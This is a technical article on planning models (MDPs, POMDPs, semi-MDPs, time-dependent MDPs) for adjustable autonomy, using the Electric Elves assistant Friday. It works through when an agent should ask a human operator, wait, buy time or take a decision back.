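# Continuous-time Markov decision processes for adjustable autonomy

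## Adjustable autonomy and the decision models behind it

Adjustable autonomy is an agent's ability to change, while it works, which decisions it makes itself and which it passes to others. The agent is usually a program or a robot, and the other party is usually a person, called the operator. A transfer of control means handing over the right to make one decision, or taking it back. The response time is the time between the agent's request and the operator's answer, and the agent cannot know it in advance.

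*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes Friday, a software assistant given to each member of a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Among other jobs, Friday had to decide before a meeting began whether its user would arrive on time. The user could answer more reliably than Friday, but might be driving or ignore the message. Meanwhile, the other attendees sat waiting in the meeting room. Their lost time was the wait cost, the loss that builds up while a decision remains unmade.

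The group's early version of Friday learned from each user's past choices when to ask and when to act alone, but once it had asked, it waited indefinitely. The developers then had Friday make the decision itself if it got no answer within five minutes. This caused new problems. One Friday agent reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Each delay followed a rule that Friday had correctly learned, but a single longer delay would have annoyed everybody much less. To let Friday plan ahead over a sequence of choices with uncertain outcomes, Scerri and colleagues turned to Markov decision processes.

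Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes systems that leave human help out of their plans from systems that plan for it, including the chance that it comes late or not at all. The Curiosity rover on Mars, his example of the first kind, enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities and waits for engineers on Earth. A planner for adjustable autonomy has to include human help in its plans. Recently, this has also become necessary for agents built on language models, where one person may oversee several at once. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study agents that lack a piece of information and can search for it, ask the person, or work on other parts of the task while the question is pending.

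### The handover as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, models a decision made over several steps. A state contains everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In each state the agent chooses an action, and a transition probability gives the chance of each possible next state. The agent receives a reward, which may be negative, at each step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. The model assumes that the agent observes the current state completely and correctly and that it knows the transition probabilities, as MIT's lecture slides *Markov decision processes* (2026) explain.

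Scerri and colleagues define Friday's state by who has control of the decision, whether anyone has answered, and what time it is. Friday can transfer control to a person or to itself, wait, or delay the meeting. If the user has control, the probability of moving to an "answered" state in the next step is the probability that the user's response time ends within that step. Friday incurs a penalty for waiting in each interval that passes without an answer. When someone answers, Friday receives a reward equal to the expected quality of that person's decision.

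The state a model needs depends on the kind of handover. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a language model's answer goes either straight to the user or to a queue of human experts, and the state is the queue length and the model's confidence in its answer. In *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) add to the state who holds the initiative and how the human may respond. They report a proof that the result is still a standard MDP, but leave the proof and the experiments to a longer version, so they have published little support so far for their claim that the added detail produces richer behaviour.

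With a deadline, the number of steps is finite. Write $V_n(s)$ for the best value the agent can expect from state $s$ with $n$ steps left. The Bellman equation ties it to the value with one step fewer:

$$V_n(s)=\max_{a}\Big[R_n(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_n(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{n-1}(s')\Big]$$

Here $R_n(s,a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ in the coming step, $P_n(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $V_0(s)$ is the value of state $s$ when time runs out. Backward induction solves the equation. It starts at the deadline, where no choices remain, and works back to the present one step at a time, using the values just computed to find the best action in each state.

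In an example with invented numbers, Friday has asked the user and has no answer yet. An answer from the user is worth 10, a decision by Friday is worth 6, and a meeting still undecided at the deadline is worth 0. The user answers in any one minute with probability 0.2, so the average response time is five minutes. The penalty for waiting through a minute is 0.125 when five minutes remain, and it doubles with each further minute as the room fills up. With one minute left, waiting is worth $-2+0.2\times10+0.8\times0=0$, so Friday should decide. With two minutes left, waiting is worth $-1+0.2\times10+0.8\times6=5.8$, since Friday can still decide a minute later if the user stays silent. The remaining rows are calculated the same way.

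| Minutes left | Cost of waiting one minute | Value of deciding now | Value of waiting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | decide |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 5.8 | decide |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 6.3 | wait |
| 4 | 0.25 | 6 | 6.79 | wait |
| 5 | 0.125 | 6 | 7.31 | wait |

Friday should therefore wait for the user until two minutes remain and then take the decision back.

One backward sweep is enough here because every action moves the clock forward. Scerri and colleagues, however, model delaying the meeting as a jump to an earlier time, so a planner that allows delays must either count them in the state or repeat the sweep until the values stop changing.

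### When the state is hidden

Friday may not know whether its user is looking at the phone or has left it in the car. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, covers this situation. The true state is hidden, the agent receives observations that depend on it, and the planner acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule updates the belief $b$:

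$$b'(s')\propto O(o\mid s',a)\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

where $O$ is the probability of the observation in the new state. Silence is an observation too. Suppose an attentive user answers in any given minute with probability 0.4 and a distracted one with probability 0.05, that Friday begins by thinking the two equally likely, and that the user's attention does not change. After one silent minute the probability that the user is attentive drops to about 0.39, and after two to about 0.29. Sometimes a simple count can replace the belief. In the model of Wang and colleagues an agent does not know whether the missing information is in its records at all, but the number of failed searches sums up everything it has learned on that point. The count goes into the state and the problem remains an ordinary MDP.

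### Four treatments of time

The table above divides time into minutes, as in a fixed-step MDP, where every action takes one step or a known number of steps and time is measured by counting steps. Three other models treat time as continuous and differ in the durations they allow.

In a textbook continuous-time MDP (CTMDP), the waiting time in each state is exponentially distributed. *Optimal Continuous Time Markov Decisions* (Butkova, Hatefi and colleagues, 2015) defines a rate $R(s,a,s')$ for each state, action and next state. The rates out of a state under an action add up to an exit rate $E(s,a)$, and the process is still in that state after time $t$ with probability $e^{-E(s,a)t}$. When it leaves, it goes to $s'$ with probability $R(s,a,s')/E(s,a)$. An exponential wait has no memory, so a user who has been silent for ten minutes is exactly as likely to answer in the next minute as one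 whom Friday has just asked. This assumption keeps the mathematics simple, but it is a doubtful description of how people respond.

Butkova and colleagues also distinguish early policies, which fix the action on entering a state, from late policies, which may change the action while the process stays there. If a handover model treats "the user has control" as a single state, taking control back from a user who has not answered requires a late policy.

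A semi-Markov decision process, or semi-MDP, drops the exponential assumption. An action's duration can follow any distribution, so the model can represent an operator who nearly always needs between two and four minutes. The distribution depends on the state and the action, but not on the time of day.

Boyan and Littman removed that last limit in *Exact Solutions to Time-Dependent MDPs* (2000). Their time-dependent MDP, or TMDP, pairs each discrete state with a continuous clock, and both the outcome and the duration of an action may depend on the time. In one example, a commuter can catch the 8 o'clock train by leaving home before 7:50 but will miss it by leaving later. The value of a state is a function of time, and the policy assigns an action to each pair of state and time. In a larger commuting problem, driving to the station from a junction in heavy traffic was the better choice only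 when a train was due to leave soon, though not too soon. At other times, driving the whole way was better.

### Why a deadline needs a clock

In all five rows of Friday's table, the user has control and has not answered, and only the time differs. Yet the best action changes between three minutes and two. A stationary policy, which depends only on the state and leaves time out of it, has to choose the same action in every row. Without randomizing, Friday could either always decide at once, for a value of 6, or always wait, for about 4.75. The time-dependent policy is worth 7.31. Introductory course slides from UMass Amherst also state the general point that a finite horizon gives policies that depend on the time left.

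In *RIAACT* (2008), Schurr, Marecki and Tambe objected to semi-MDPs for adjustable autonomy because a semi-MDP's policy depends only on the state, which makes reasoning about deadlines problematic. They chose a TMDP for their planner, RIAACT, and in a small test problem the best action depended on how much time was left. If a human had control with more than 3.6 seconds left, the human should try to decide. With less time, control should pass to the agent, whose decisions were quicker but worse on average.

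Their objection holds for the standard stationary semi-MDP but not for all semi-MDPs. *Optimal stopping time on semi-Markov processes with finite horizon* (2021) describes one in which the decision maker chooses based on the current state and the remaining planning time, but can choose again only when the process moves to a new state. Friday could therefore take the remaining time into account when it asked the user, but could not act again until the user answered. To take back control during the wait, it would need a model that divides the wait into shorter steps or lets the agent interrupt an action. *Improving adjustable autonomy strategies for time critical domains* (2009) added interruptible actions to the TMDP.

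An optimal policy can still need a clock when waiting times are exponential. In *Finite Optimal Control for Time-Bounded Reachability in CTMDPs and Continuous-Time Markov Games*, Rabe and Schewe (2010) proved that when the aim is to reach a goal in a CTMDP before a time limit, an optimal policy depends only on the current state and the remaining time, and changes its choices only finitely often. In their small example, with a time limit of 1, the best moment to switch actions is $\tfrac12\ln 2$, or about 0.35, before the end. The take-back time, which is how long an agent waits for an answer before deciding for itself, is a switching point of this kind.

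The state does not need to include time when there is no deadline and the penalty for delay is the same in every period. Wang and colleagues assume both, so their model leaves time out. For each task, the state records the work left, the failed searches, and whether the missing information is unresolved, pending with the person, or resolved.

The term "continuous-time MDP" can mislead newcomers, because writers on adjustable autonomy often use it for what is strictly a TMDP. Boyan and Littman describe the TMDP as "an undiscounted continuous-time MDP", and the "CT" in RIAACT stands for "continuous time", although the human's decision time in its test problem follows a normal distribution. In the literature on verifying computer systems, CTMDPs have exponential waiting times, and the algorithms rely on that distribution.

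### The choice of a time step

The designer of a planner like Friday's must decide early whether to divide time into steps. With coarse steps, the planner mistimes the handover. If Friday could act only once every five minutes, it would have to choose between deciding immediately and waiting until the deadline. It would decide immediately and get 6, although 7.31 was available. Shorter steps place the take-back time more precisely, but halving the step doubles the number of time points at which the planner must solve for every state. The delay model of Scerri and colleagues already had 2,800 states for a single meeting, largely because of its fine time steps. A solver that treats time as continuous avoids these steps, but it requires more complicated mathematics and restricts the durations it can handle.

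## Specifying the decision by answer quality, response time and wait cost

The planner needs a value for each possible handover, whichever time step or solver the designer chooses. Scerri and colleagues calculate this value from four inputs.

The expected quality of a decision is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its value. A decision maker who errs often, or whose errors do serious harm, therefore has a low expected quality. Quality can change with time. For example, a user usually knows better shortly before a meeting whether she will arrive on time than she did that morning.

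Each person or agent who could decide has a separate probability density $p(t)$ for response time. The wait cost $W(t)$ is the total cost of delay up to time $t$. It never falls, and Scerri and colleagues assume that it stops rising at a deadline, after which further delay does no more harm.

The last input describes actions that gain time. Each such action, written $\mathcal D$, has a size and a fixed cost. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to begin, the wait cost then grows as slowly as it did 15 minutes earlier. Friday incurs the fixed cost once, for disrupting everyone's schedule.

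### Strategies and one-shot transfers

A transfer-of-control strategy is a planned sequence of transfers and actions that gain time, which the agent follows until whoever has control makes the decision. In the notation of Scerri and colleagues, $H(5)A$ means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides for itself. $H\mathcal{D}A$ adds an action to gain time before the agent takes control back. With three possible decision makers and four transfers, there are $3^4=81$ possible sequences, not counting the choice of how long to wait after each transfer. The model leaves out strategies that ask several people at once.

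A one-shot transfer is either $H$ alone, where the agent hands over the decision and waits indefinitely for an answer, or $A$ alone, where the agent decides immediately. Much of the earlier work on adjustable autonomy used one-shot transfers. Some systems compared the expected utilities of the two options, while others handed over control when the agent was uncertain or when an error could do serious harm. Horvitz's calendar assistant LookOut chose between acting, not acting and opening a dialogue with the user, but did not allow for a user who fails to answer in time. When Scerri and colleagues modeled LookOut's problem in their own framework without a wait cost, they got the same choices as Horvitz. With a substantial wait cost, the best choice could change.

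A similar test appears in recent work on "learning to defer", in which a program either uses its own prediction or passes the case to an expert. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the consultation fee. A fixed fee suits an expert who answers at once. But when the response time is random, the cost of asking depends on how long the answer takes, and the agent can limit that cost by taking back control.

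But the time limit has to suit the decision. Friday's early five-minute rule amounted to using $H(5)A$ whenever Friday asked its user. Scerri and colleagues calculate that this strategy does well when Friday's decision is about as good as the user's, but very badly when the user's is ten times better. That fits what happened when the rule led Friday to cancel the weekly research meeting.

### The expected utility of a strategy

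Take the strategy of asking an operator and taking control back at time $T$ if no answer has come. Let $R$ be the response time, and let $Q_H(t)$ and $Q_A(t)$ be the expected quality of a decision at time $t$ by the operator and by the agent. The expected utility is

$$EU(T)=\int_0^T p(t)\,[Q_H(t)-W(t)]\,dt+\Pr(R>T)\,[Q_A(T)-W(T)]$$

The integral weights the quality of the operator's answer at each possible moment, less the wait cost so far, by the probability density of an answer at that moment. The second term covers the case in which the operator has not answered by $T$ and the agent decides, which the formula assumes it can do instantly. A longer strategy needs one more term for each further period in which one party has control. Setting $T=0$ gives the one-shot strategy $A$, and letting $T$ grow without limit gives $H$.

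In a running example, the operator's answer is worth 10 and the agent's own decision is worth 4. The response time is exponential with a mean of 5 minutes, so the operator answers at a rate of $r=0.2$ per minute. The wait cost after $t$ minutes is $W(t)=e^{0.3t}-1$, which starts at zero and grows faster and faster. For these numbers the formula reduces to

$$EU(T)=4+6\,(1-e^{-0.2T})-3\,(e^{0.1T}-1)$$

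| Longest wait before the agent decides (minutes) | Chance of an answer in time | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 33% | 5.31 |
| 4 | 55% | 5.83 |
| 4.62 | 60% | 5.86 |
| 5 | 63% | 5.85 |
| 8 | 80% | 5.11 |
| 10 | 86% | 4.03 |
| 15 | 95% | −0.74 |

The best wait is 4.62 minutes. The curve is nearly flat around that point, so waiting five minutes loses only about 0.01. Asking and then waiting more than about ten minutes is worse than not asking.

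An agent restricted to one-shot transfers would decide alone in this example and get 4. If it asked and waited indefinitely, its expected wait cost would be infinite, because the cost grows faster than the chance of continued silence shrinks. An agent that can take control back gets 5.86 by asking the same operator. Scerri and colleagues also found that waiting indefinitely was worse than deciding at once when they put approximate figures for Friday into their formula. Deciding at once scored about 15, while waiting indefinitely scored between −277 and about $-2\times10^{17}$, depending on the meeting and where the user was.

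### When to take control back

Suppose the operator has not answered by time $T$ and the agent considers waiting a moment longer. In each minute of waiting, an answer comes at rate $r$ and improves the decision by $10-4$. Meanwhile the wait cost grows at rate $W'(T)$. The agent should therefore wait while

$$r\,(10-4)>W'(T)$$

The left side is 1.2 per minute and the right side is $0.3e^{0.3T}$. They are equal when $e^{0.3T}=4$, so the take-back time is $\ln(4)/0.3=4.62$ minutes. Differentiating $EU(T)$ gives the same result. The wait cost already accrued does not appear in the rule, because the agent bears it whether it keeps waiting or decides.

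The first lemma of Scerri and colleagues gives the condition for taking control back at all. When the qualities are constant, the agent should plan to do so if, at some time $t$ before the deadline,

$$E[W(R)\mid R>t]-W(t)>Q_H-Q_A$$

The left side is the expected further wait cost if the agent leaves control with an operator who has not yet answered. When this exceeds the gain from the operator's better answer, adding $A$ to the end of the strategy improves it. This is more likely when wait costs grow faster, the operator responds more slowly, or the gap in answer quality is smaller.

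With exponential response times and a wait cost that grows steadily, the left side never changes, because the expected further wait is still 5 minutes however long the operator has been silent. At a cost of 0.5 per minute, that wait costs 2.5, which is less than the gain of 6, so the agent should ask and never take control back. Its expected utility is 7.5. At 1.5 per minute, the wait costs 7.5, and the agent should decide immediately for a value of 4, since asking and waiting would yield only 2.5. Whatever the cost per minute, the agent gains nothing by asking and later taking control back, because nothing relevant has changed in the meantime. The model of Wang and colleagues also has a constant cost of delay and makes the person equally likely to be available in every period. With a single task, a question in that model therefore stays open until the person answers or the agent finds the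 information itself.

Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2000), in *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues*, derived the same rule for callers on hold who cannot see how long the queue is. A caller gains a fixed reward from being served and incurs a fixed cost per minute of waiting. The hazard rate is the rate at which service comes now, given that it has not come yet. If the hazard rate is constant or rising, the caller should either hang up immediately or hold until someone answers. If it is falling, the caller should hang up when it drops to the cost per minute divided by the reward. For an agent, the reward is the gap in quality between the operator's decision and its own.

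Real callers do give up partway. Mandelbaum and Shimkin cite AT&T studies in which 44% of callers had hung up after 15 seconds and 69% after 30. To account for this, they added a chance that the system has lost the call and will never answer. The longer a caller waits, the more likely it is that the call was lost, so the hazard rate eventually falls. An agent's message can also be lost. Suppose one request in five never reaches the operator, the others get exponential response times as before, and the wait cost is a constant 0.3 per minute. The agent should then take control back after about 12.4 minutes, whereas it should wait indefinitely if every message arrived.

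Shimkin and Mandelbaum (2004) showed in *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues* that a caller may also rationally give up partway when waiting costs grow faster than linearly, even without lost calls, as happens in the running example. They also distinguished a myopic choice, which stops as soon as waiting a little longer no longer raises utility, from the choice with the highest utility overall. The difference matters when the wait cost stops rising at a deadline. If the cost in the running example stopped rising after eight minutes, and a late answer kept its full value, waiting indefinitely would yield 6.32, more than the 5.86 from taking control back at 4.62 minutes. The utility integral of Scerri and colleagues counts late answers in this way, whereas their MDP ends at the deadline. A designer has to decide whether late answers still count in the task before relying on the take-back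 rule.

### When buying time pays

According to the second lemma, adding $\mathcal D$ to a strategy is worthwhile if the expected reduction in wait cost exceeds the cost of the action. Scerri and colleagues found that this reduction is largest when the operator's response rate is moderate. An operator who rarely responds will probably not respond during the extra time either, and one who responds quickly rarely needs it.

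Suppose the agent in the running example can postpone the meeting by five minutes when it asks. Postponing moves the take-back time from 4.62 to 9.62 minutes and raises the expected utility, before subtracting the cost of postponing, from 5.86 to 8.04. The agent should therefore postpone if the cost is at most 2.18. A second postponement made at the same moment adds 1.14, and a third adds 0.50. If the agent has to make all its postponements at the start, it should make two if each costs 1, three if each costs 0.4, and none if each costs 3.

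The third lemma generalises this by showing that, for any number of time-buying actions, some combination of response times, wait costs and qualities makes that number optimal. The designer therefore cannot fix the length of the strategy in advance.

If the agent can postpone at any time for a fixed penalty, it may keep postponing forever. Each postponement returns it to an earlier point on the cost curve, and because response times are exponential, the time already spent waiting does not affect how much longer a response will take. So if postponing is worthwhile at some point on the curve, it is worthwhile every time the agent returns there. Scerri and colleagues avoid this by increasing the penalty with each postponement, because attendees mind a third postponement much more than the first.

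Together, the lemmas imply that no strategy is best for every decision. In the calculations for Friday, when the meeting was small and the user was in the office, the strategy of asking, buying time and then deciding scored 42.05, slightly above the 41.9 for asking and then deciding. When the user was away from the department, buying time lowered the score from 31.4 to 28.0. For a large meeting in which an absent user had only a passive role, asking first and deciding at once both scored 14.6.

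### How often more than one transfer is best

To test whether longer strategies are useful outside their own office, Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of between 3 and 25 possible decision makers. Each had an exponentially distributed response time and a constant decision quality, both chosen at random. One agent in each group could decide instantly, but its decisions were the worst in the group. The wait cost grew exponentially at a rate that varied from group to group, and the size and cost of the time-buying action were also random. The researchers then found the optimal strategy for each group.

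In 70% of cases, the optimal strategy contained more than one transfer of control. When the wait cost grew very slowly, most optimal strategies gave the decision to the best decision maker and did not transfer it again. When it grew quickly, most gave the best decision maker a short time to decide and then returned control to the fast agent. Strategies were most varied at intermediate rates, where they often included several transfers and several time-buying actions. The longest optimal strategy for a group usually had fewer than eight actions.

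The 70% figure applies to these simulated groups, and the share in any real workplace could be quite different. The experiment used only exponential wait costs, which favour taking control back, and always included an agent that could decide instantly. If wait costs had grown steadily instead, with the same exponential response times, returning control to that agent would never have been worthwhile. The experiment also assumed that the planner had exact values for every input.

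### Estimating the inputs

An agent can estimate answer quality from past decisions, but its records are often one-sided. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* learns how accurate a language model is at each level of the model's stated confidence, using human feedback that arrives late and depends on which answers the system sent to experts. An agent that stops asking at some confidence level therefore stops collecting evidence about whether that decision was right.

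A designer can estimate response times from a log of requests and answers, as long as the estimate also counts the requests that nobody answered. Suppose an agent has made ten requests with a five-minute limit. Operators answered six of them, after two minutes on average, and had not answered the other four when the agent took control back. Using only the answered requests gives a mean response time of two minutes, which is far too short. If response times are exponential, the correct estimate of the rate is the number of answers divided by the total waiting time, or $6/(12+20)=0.19$ per minute, which gives a mean of 5.3 minutes. A single average can still mislead because response times may depend on how the user is reached. Scerri and colleagues used five minutes for a user at a workstation but an hour for one reached on a handheld device.

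Wait cost is the hardest input to estimate because no log records it directly. A designer can ask the people affected how long they would want the agent to wait before deciding. If they say 4.62 minutes, the take-back rule, with the running example's response rate and quality gap, implies that they think the cost is rising by 1.2 per minute at that point in the wait.

Keeping the costs of asking separate from the cost of delay also helps. Wang and colleagues charge one amount for notifying the person and another for the person's time in answering, so a question that the agent withdraws incurs only the notification charge. In the running example, the notification charge does not change the take-back time, because the agent has already incurred it by then, but asking is worthwhile only if that charge is below 1.86. A charge of 1 for answering lowers the net value of the operator's answer from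 10 to 9, which reduces the take-back time to about 4.0 minutes.

Errors in some of these inputs matter more than errors in others. If the quality gap is $g$ and the wait cost is $e^{bt}-1$, the take-back time is $\ln(rg/b)/b$. Errors in the response rate $r$ and the gap $g$ affect only the logarithm, while an error in the growth rate $b$ also changes the divisor. The next table shows how the running example changes when the agent plans with a wrong value for one input.

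| Error in the agent's plan | Take-back time (minutes) | Expected utility under the true values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.62 | 5.86 |
| Response rate or quality gap half its true value | 2.31 | 5.44 |
| Response rate or quality gap double its true value | 6.93 | 5.50 |
| Growth rate of wait cost double its true value | 1.16 | 4.87 |
| Growth rate of wait cost half its true value | 13.86 | 0.63 |

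Underestimating how fast the wait cost grows is by far the most harmful mistake here. It makes the agent wait almost 14 minutes and end up much worse off than if it had never asked. A designer who is unsure about the growth rate should therefore choose a high estimate.

Scerri and colleagues tested Friday's policy by changing the weights in its reward function. Small changes to the penalty for rescheduling or for keeping attendees waiting made little difference near the values they used. Over most of the range they tried, the policy was much more sensitive to the assumed value of a meeting held without the user, which affects both the rewards of the actions and the quality of Friday's own decision. They counted the states in which Friday would take each action, so their results do not show how much utility would be lost through an error.

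## Planning in fixed time steps with an MDP

The expected-utility formula scores one planned strategy at a time. Friday also had to react to events during a wait, such as its user leaving the office, so it needed the best action for every possible situation. An MDP provides this, but the designer must first convert the continuous response times and wait costs into fixed time steps.

### From response times to transition probabilities

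The handover MDP of Scerri and colleagues divides the time before the deadline into slices with boundaries $t_0,t_1,\dots,t_n$. Its state records the current slice, who has control, and any answer given. Transferring control or waiting moves the clock forward by one slice. An action that gains time moves the clock back instantly, so nobody can answer during that action. The process ends when someone answers or the deadline arrives.

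The designer then needs the probability $q_k$ that an operator who has not answered by $t_k$ will answer before $t_{k+1}$. If $p(t)$ is the density of the response time, measured from the request, then

$$q_k=\frac{\int_{t_k}^{t_{k+1}}p(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_k}^{\infty}p(t)\,dt}$$

Scerri and colleagues write only the numerator. The division is necessary because, if the operator has not answered yet, the response time must be longer than the time already elapsed. In the running example, with a mean response time of five minutes and five-minute slices, an operator who has not yet answered does so with probability 0.63 in every slice. The numerator alone falls to 0.23 in the second slice and 0.09 in the third, so an agent that planned with those numbers would give up on the operator too early.

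For exponential response times with rate $r$ and slices of length $h$, the formula reduces to $q=1-e^{-rh}$. A common shortcut is to use $rh$ instead. This gives 0.20 rather than 0.18 for a one-minute slice, which is close, but for a five-minute slice it gives a probability of 1, which treats an answer as certain.

The wait cost needs similar care. In the reward table of Scerri and colleagues, an agent that waits through a slice pays $W(t_{k+1})-W(t_k)$, the whole slice's cost, even if the answer comes halfway through. With one-minute slices in the running example, this makes the planner take control back after four minutes, although five would be better. It also values its plan at 5.67 when the plan is really worth 5.83. With three-minute slices it takes control back after three minutes, although six would be better. The designer can remove the error by charging only for the time during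 which the decision is likely to remain unmade:

$$\int_{t_k}^{t_{k+1}}W'(t)\,e^{-r(t-t_k)}\,dt$$

With this penalty and constant answer quality, the discrete model gives exactly the same value as the continuous formula for any take-back time on a slice boundary.

### The Electric Elves

Friday was part of the Electric Elves project. Besides rescheduling meetings, the Fridays found presenters, ordered lunch and tracked their users' locations, partly through handheld devices with GPS receivers.

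The first version used decision trees, which choose an option through a series of questions. At each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen attributes of the situation and asked the user what to do. It also asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From these answers it learned one tree for choosing the action and another for choosing whether to ask.

Early tests went well, but the system failed badly once it ran around the clock. Friday cancelled the weekly research meeting, postponed another meeting almost 50 times, and cancelled a meeting with the division director. It also volunteered Milind Tambe, one of the developers, for a presentation he did not want to give. In the last two cases, Friday had generalised too far from a few examples. Scerri and colleagues thought decision trees might eventually have learned to balance costs and allow for uncertainty, but only with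 a very large amount of training data.

The replacement was a "delay MDP" for each meeting. Its state included the record of control and answers, along with the user's location, the original meeting time, the time relative to the current schedule and the status of the meeting. The location helped predict whether the user would come, since someone away from the department just before a meeting will probably be late. The transition probabilities covered the user's movements as well as the chance of an answer.

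The reward had four main parts:

- a value for the meeting itself, and a further value if the user attended;
- a penalty for keeping the other attendees waiting;
- a penalty for each rescheduling, which became infinite at the fourth;
- a cost for contacting the user, higher for a message to a mobile phone than for a dialog box on a workstation.

These rewards addressed the earlier failures. One long delay now scored better than many short ones, and the large penalty for a mistaken cancellation made Friday ask the user before cancelling. In one policy, Friday asked the user and waited. If the user had still not answered and the situation called for it, Friday then postponed the meeting by 15 minutes on its own.

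The delay MDP has 2,800 states per meeting, which is small by today's standards. One version had 2,760 states and an average of 3.3 actions per state, so each sweep evaluated about 9,000 state-action pairs.

#### Seven months of use

Ten members of the research group used the system heavily from June to December 2000. The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without the user. Friday also ran seven auctions to choose presenters for research meetings. It chose the presenter by itself in five of them, and people chose in the other two because of unusual circumstances such as a first-time visitor.

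Scerri and colleagues report that Friday never repeated its earlier serious failures after the switch to MDPs. Its remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes sooner than necessary. Group members sent very few emails about late meetings because the Fridays relayed the news. But users felt they had less privacy with their location always on a web page, and some began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday would not decide they were late and postpone the meeting.

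The trial is good evidence that people could live with such a planner for months, but weaker evidence about the quality of its decisions. The developers were among the users, they did not run the two versions side by side, and they acknowledge that users' subjective feedback makes it hard to tell whether a decision was the best one. They compared the MDP's choices with those of the continuous formula for cases in which the user stayed in one place. If we ignore delays the MDP made before first asking, the two agreed except for a slight difference in one case.

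#### How the policy changed with its inputs

In the tests of the reward weights, Friday's policy asked the user in the most states when the penalty for rescheduling was intermediate. When the penalty was low, Friday could safely decide for itself because a mistake would do little harm. When the penalty was high, Friday could confidently decide against rescheduling.

The penalty for keeping attendees waiting had a similar effect, but for a different reason when the penalty was high. Friday then acted alone, even though its decisions were poor, because it could not risk a slow answer. At very high penalties, even postponing the same meeting a third time became worthwhile.

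When the researchers lengthened the user's average response time, the number of states in which Friday asked the user stayed fairly flat, dropped quickly over a short range, and then flattened again. The drop occurred where the expected penalty for waiting overtook the gap in quality between the user's decision and Friday's. If users' response times lie near such a drop, a modest error in estimating them could greatly change the system's behaviour.

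### How the number of states grows

Adding a clock multiplies the number of states by the deadline divided by the time step. When Scerri and colleagues added decision times to the delay MDP in three rounds, the number of states grew steadily from 2,760 to 3,320, 3,880 and then 4,400.

If response times are exponential, and therefore memoryless, the state needs only a clock to track time. For other distributions, the planner also needs the time elapsed since its request. The clock gives this time if the planner always asks at the start. If the planner can ask at any time, the state needs a second counter to track it, or two such counters if two operators receive requests at different times.

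For example, a planner with a 20-second deadline and steps of 0.1 seconds has 200 time slices. It has seven control states, which record who has control and what has been settled.

| What the state records | Upper bound on states | States left after removing impossible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Control and clock | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Control, clock and one elapsed time | 280,000 | 140,700 |
| Control, clock and two elapsed times | 56 million | 18.8 million |

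The last column leaves out states in which a request would be older than the whole process. At eight bytes per value, 56 million states take about 450 megabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Adding a third elapsed time would raise the upper bound to 11.2 billion states and about 90 gigabytes.

The designer can avoid the extra counter by treating the whole wait for an answer as one action of random duration. The action may then end in any later slice, so the value with $n$ slices left depends on all the later ones:

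$$V_n(s)=\max_a\Big[R_n(s,a)+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{s'}P_n(s',j\mid s,a)\,V_{n-j}(s')\Big]$$

Here $j$ is the number of slices the action takes, and an action that would outlast the deadline adds nothing further. With 200 slices, the sum over $j$ has 20,100 terms in total for each state and action, compared with 200 when every action takes one slice. Halving the step raises the total to 80,200, about four times as many, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of slices.

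This version is a discrete-time semi-MDP, so the agent cannot take back control during the wait. To interrupt the wait at any time slice, the agent would need the elapsed time in its state, and the number of states would then also grow quadratically.

### What coarse steps cost

A coarser step avoids all this work but restricts when the agent can act. In the running example, the best time for the agent to take back control is 4.62 minutes after the request, which gives an expected utility of 5.86. The table below shows how much expected utility the agent loses if it can take back control only at multiples of the step, with the wait cost computed exactly.

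The last column shows a changed version of the problem, in which waiting has no penalty for 4.62 minutes, but a decision that nobody has made by then becomes worthless. The best take-back time is still 4.62 minutes, with a value of 7.62.

| Step (minutes) | Best allowed take-back time in the running example (minutes) | Loss in the running example | Loss with a hard deadline at 4.62 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
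| 10 | 10 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.01 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | less than 0.001 | 0.01 |

Small timing errors reduce utility very little in the running example because its utility curve is smooth and flat at the top, where the benefit of waiting a moment longer equals the harm. The loss is roughly quadratic in the error, about $0.071x^2$ for taking control back $x$ minutes too early or too late. With a step of $h$ minutes, the nearest allowed time is at most $h/2$ from the best one, so the loss is at most about $0.018h^2$, and halving the step divides this bound by four. The estimate becomes unreliable for very long steps.

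The actual loss also depends on where the allowed times fall. Five-minute steps beat three-minute steps here only because five minutes is close to 4.62. If the steps instead follow the wall clock and Friday asks its user two minutes into a step, it can take control back after three minutes or eight, and the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.20. The time gained by an action must also be a whole number of steps, so a 15-minute postponement fits five-minute steps but not two-minute steps.

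With a hard deadline, the curve has no flat top, because the agent gains by waiting right up to 4.62 minutes. Near the deadline, it loses about 0.48 for each minute it stops early. If it stops too late, it loses the value of its own decision whenever the operator has not answered. With steps of five or ten minutes, the agent has no useful moment to take control back, so the best it can do is ask the operator and wait for an answer. The simplest correction is to count the steps backward from the deadline, so that one boundary falls on it. If the agent needs 20 seconds to carry out its own decision, the boundary should fall 20 seconds before the deadline.

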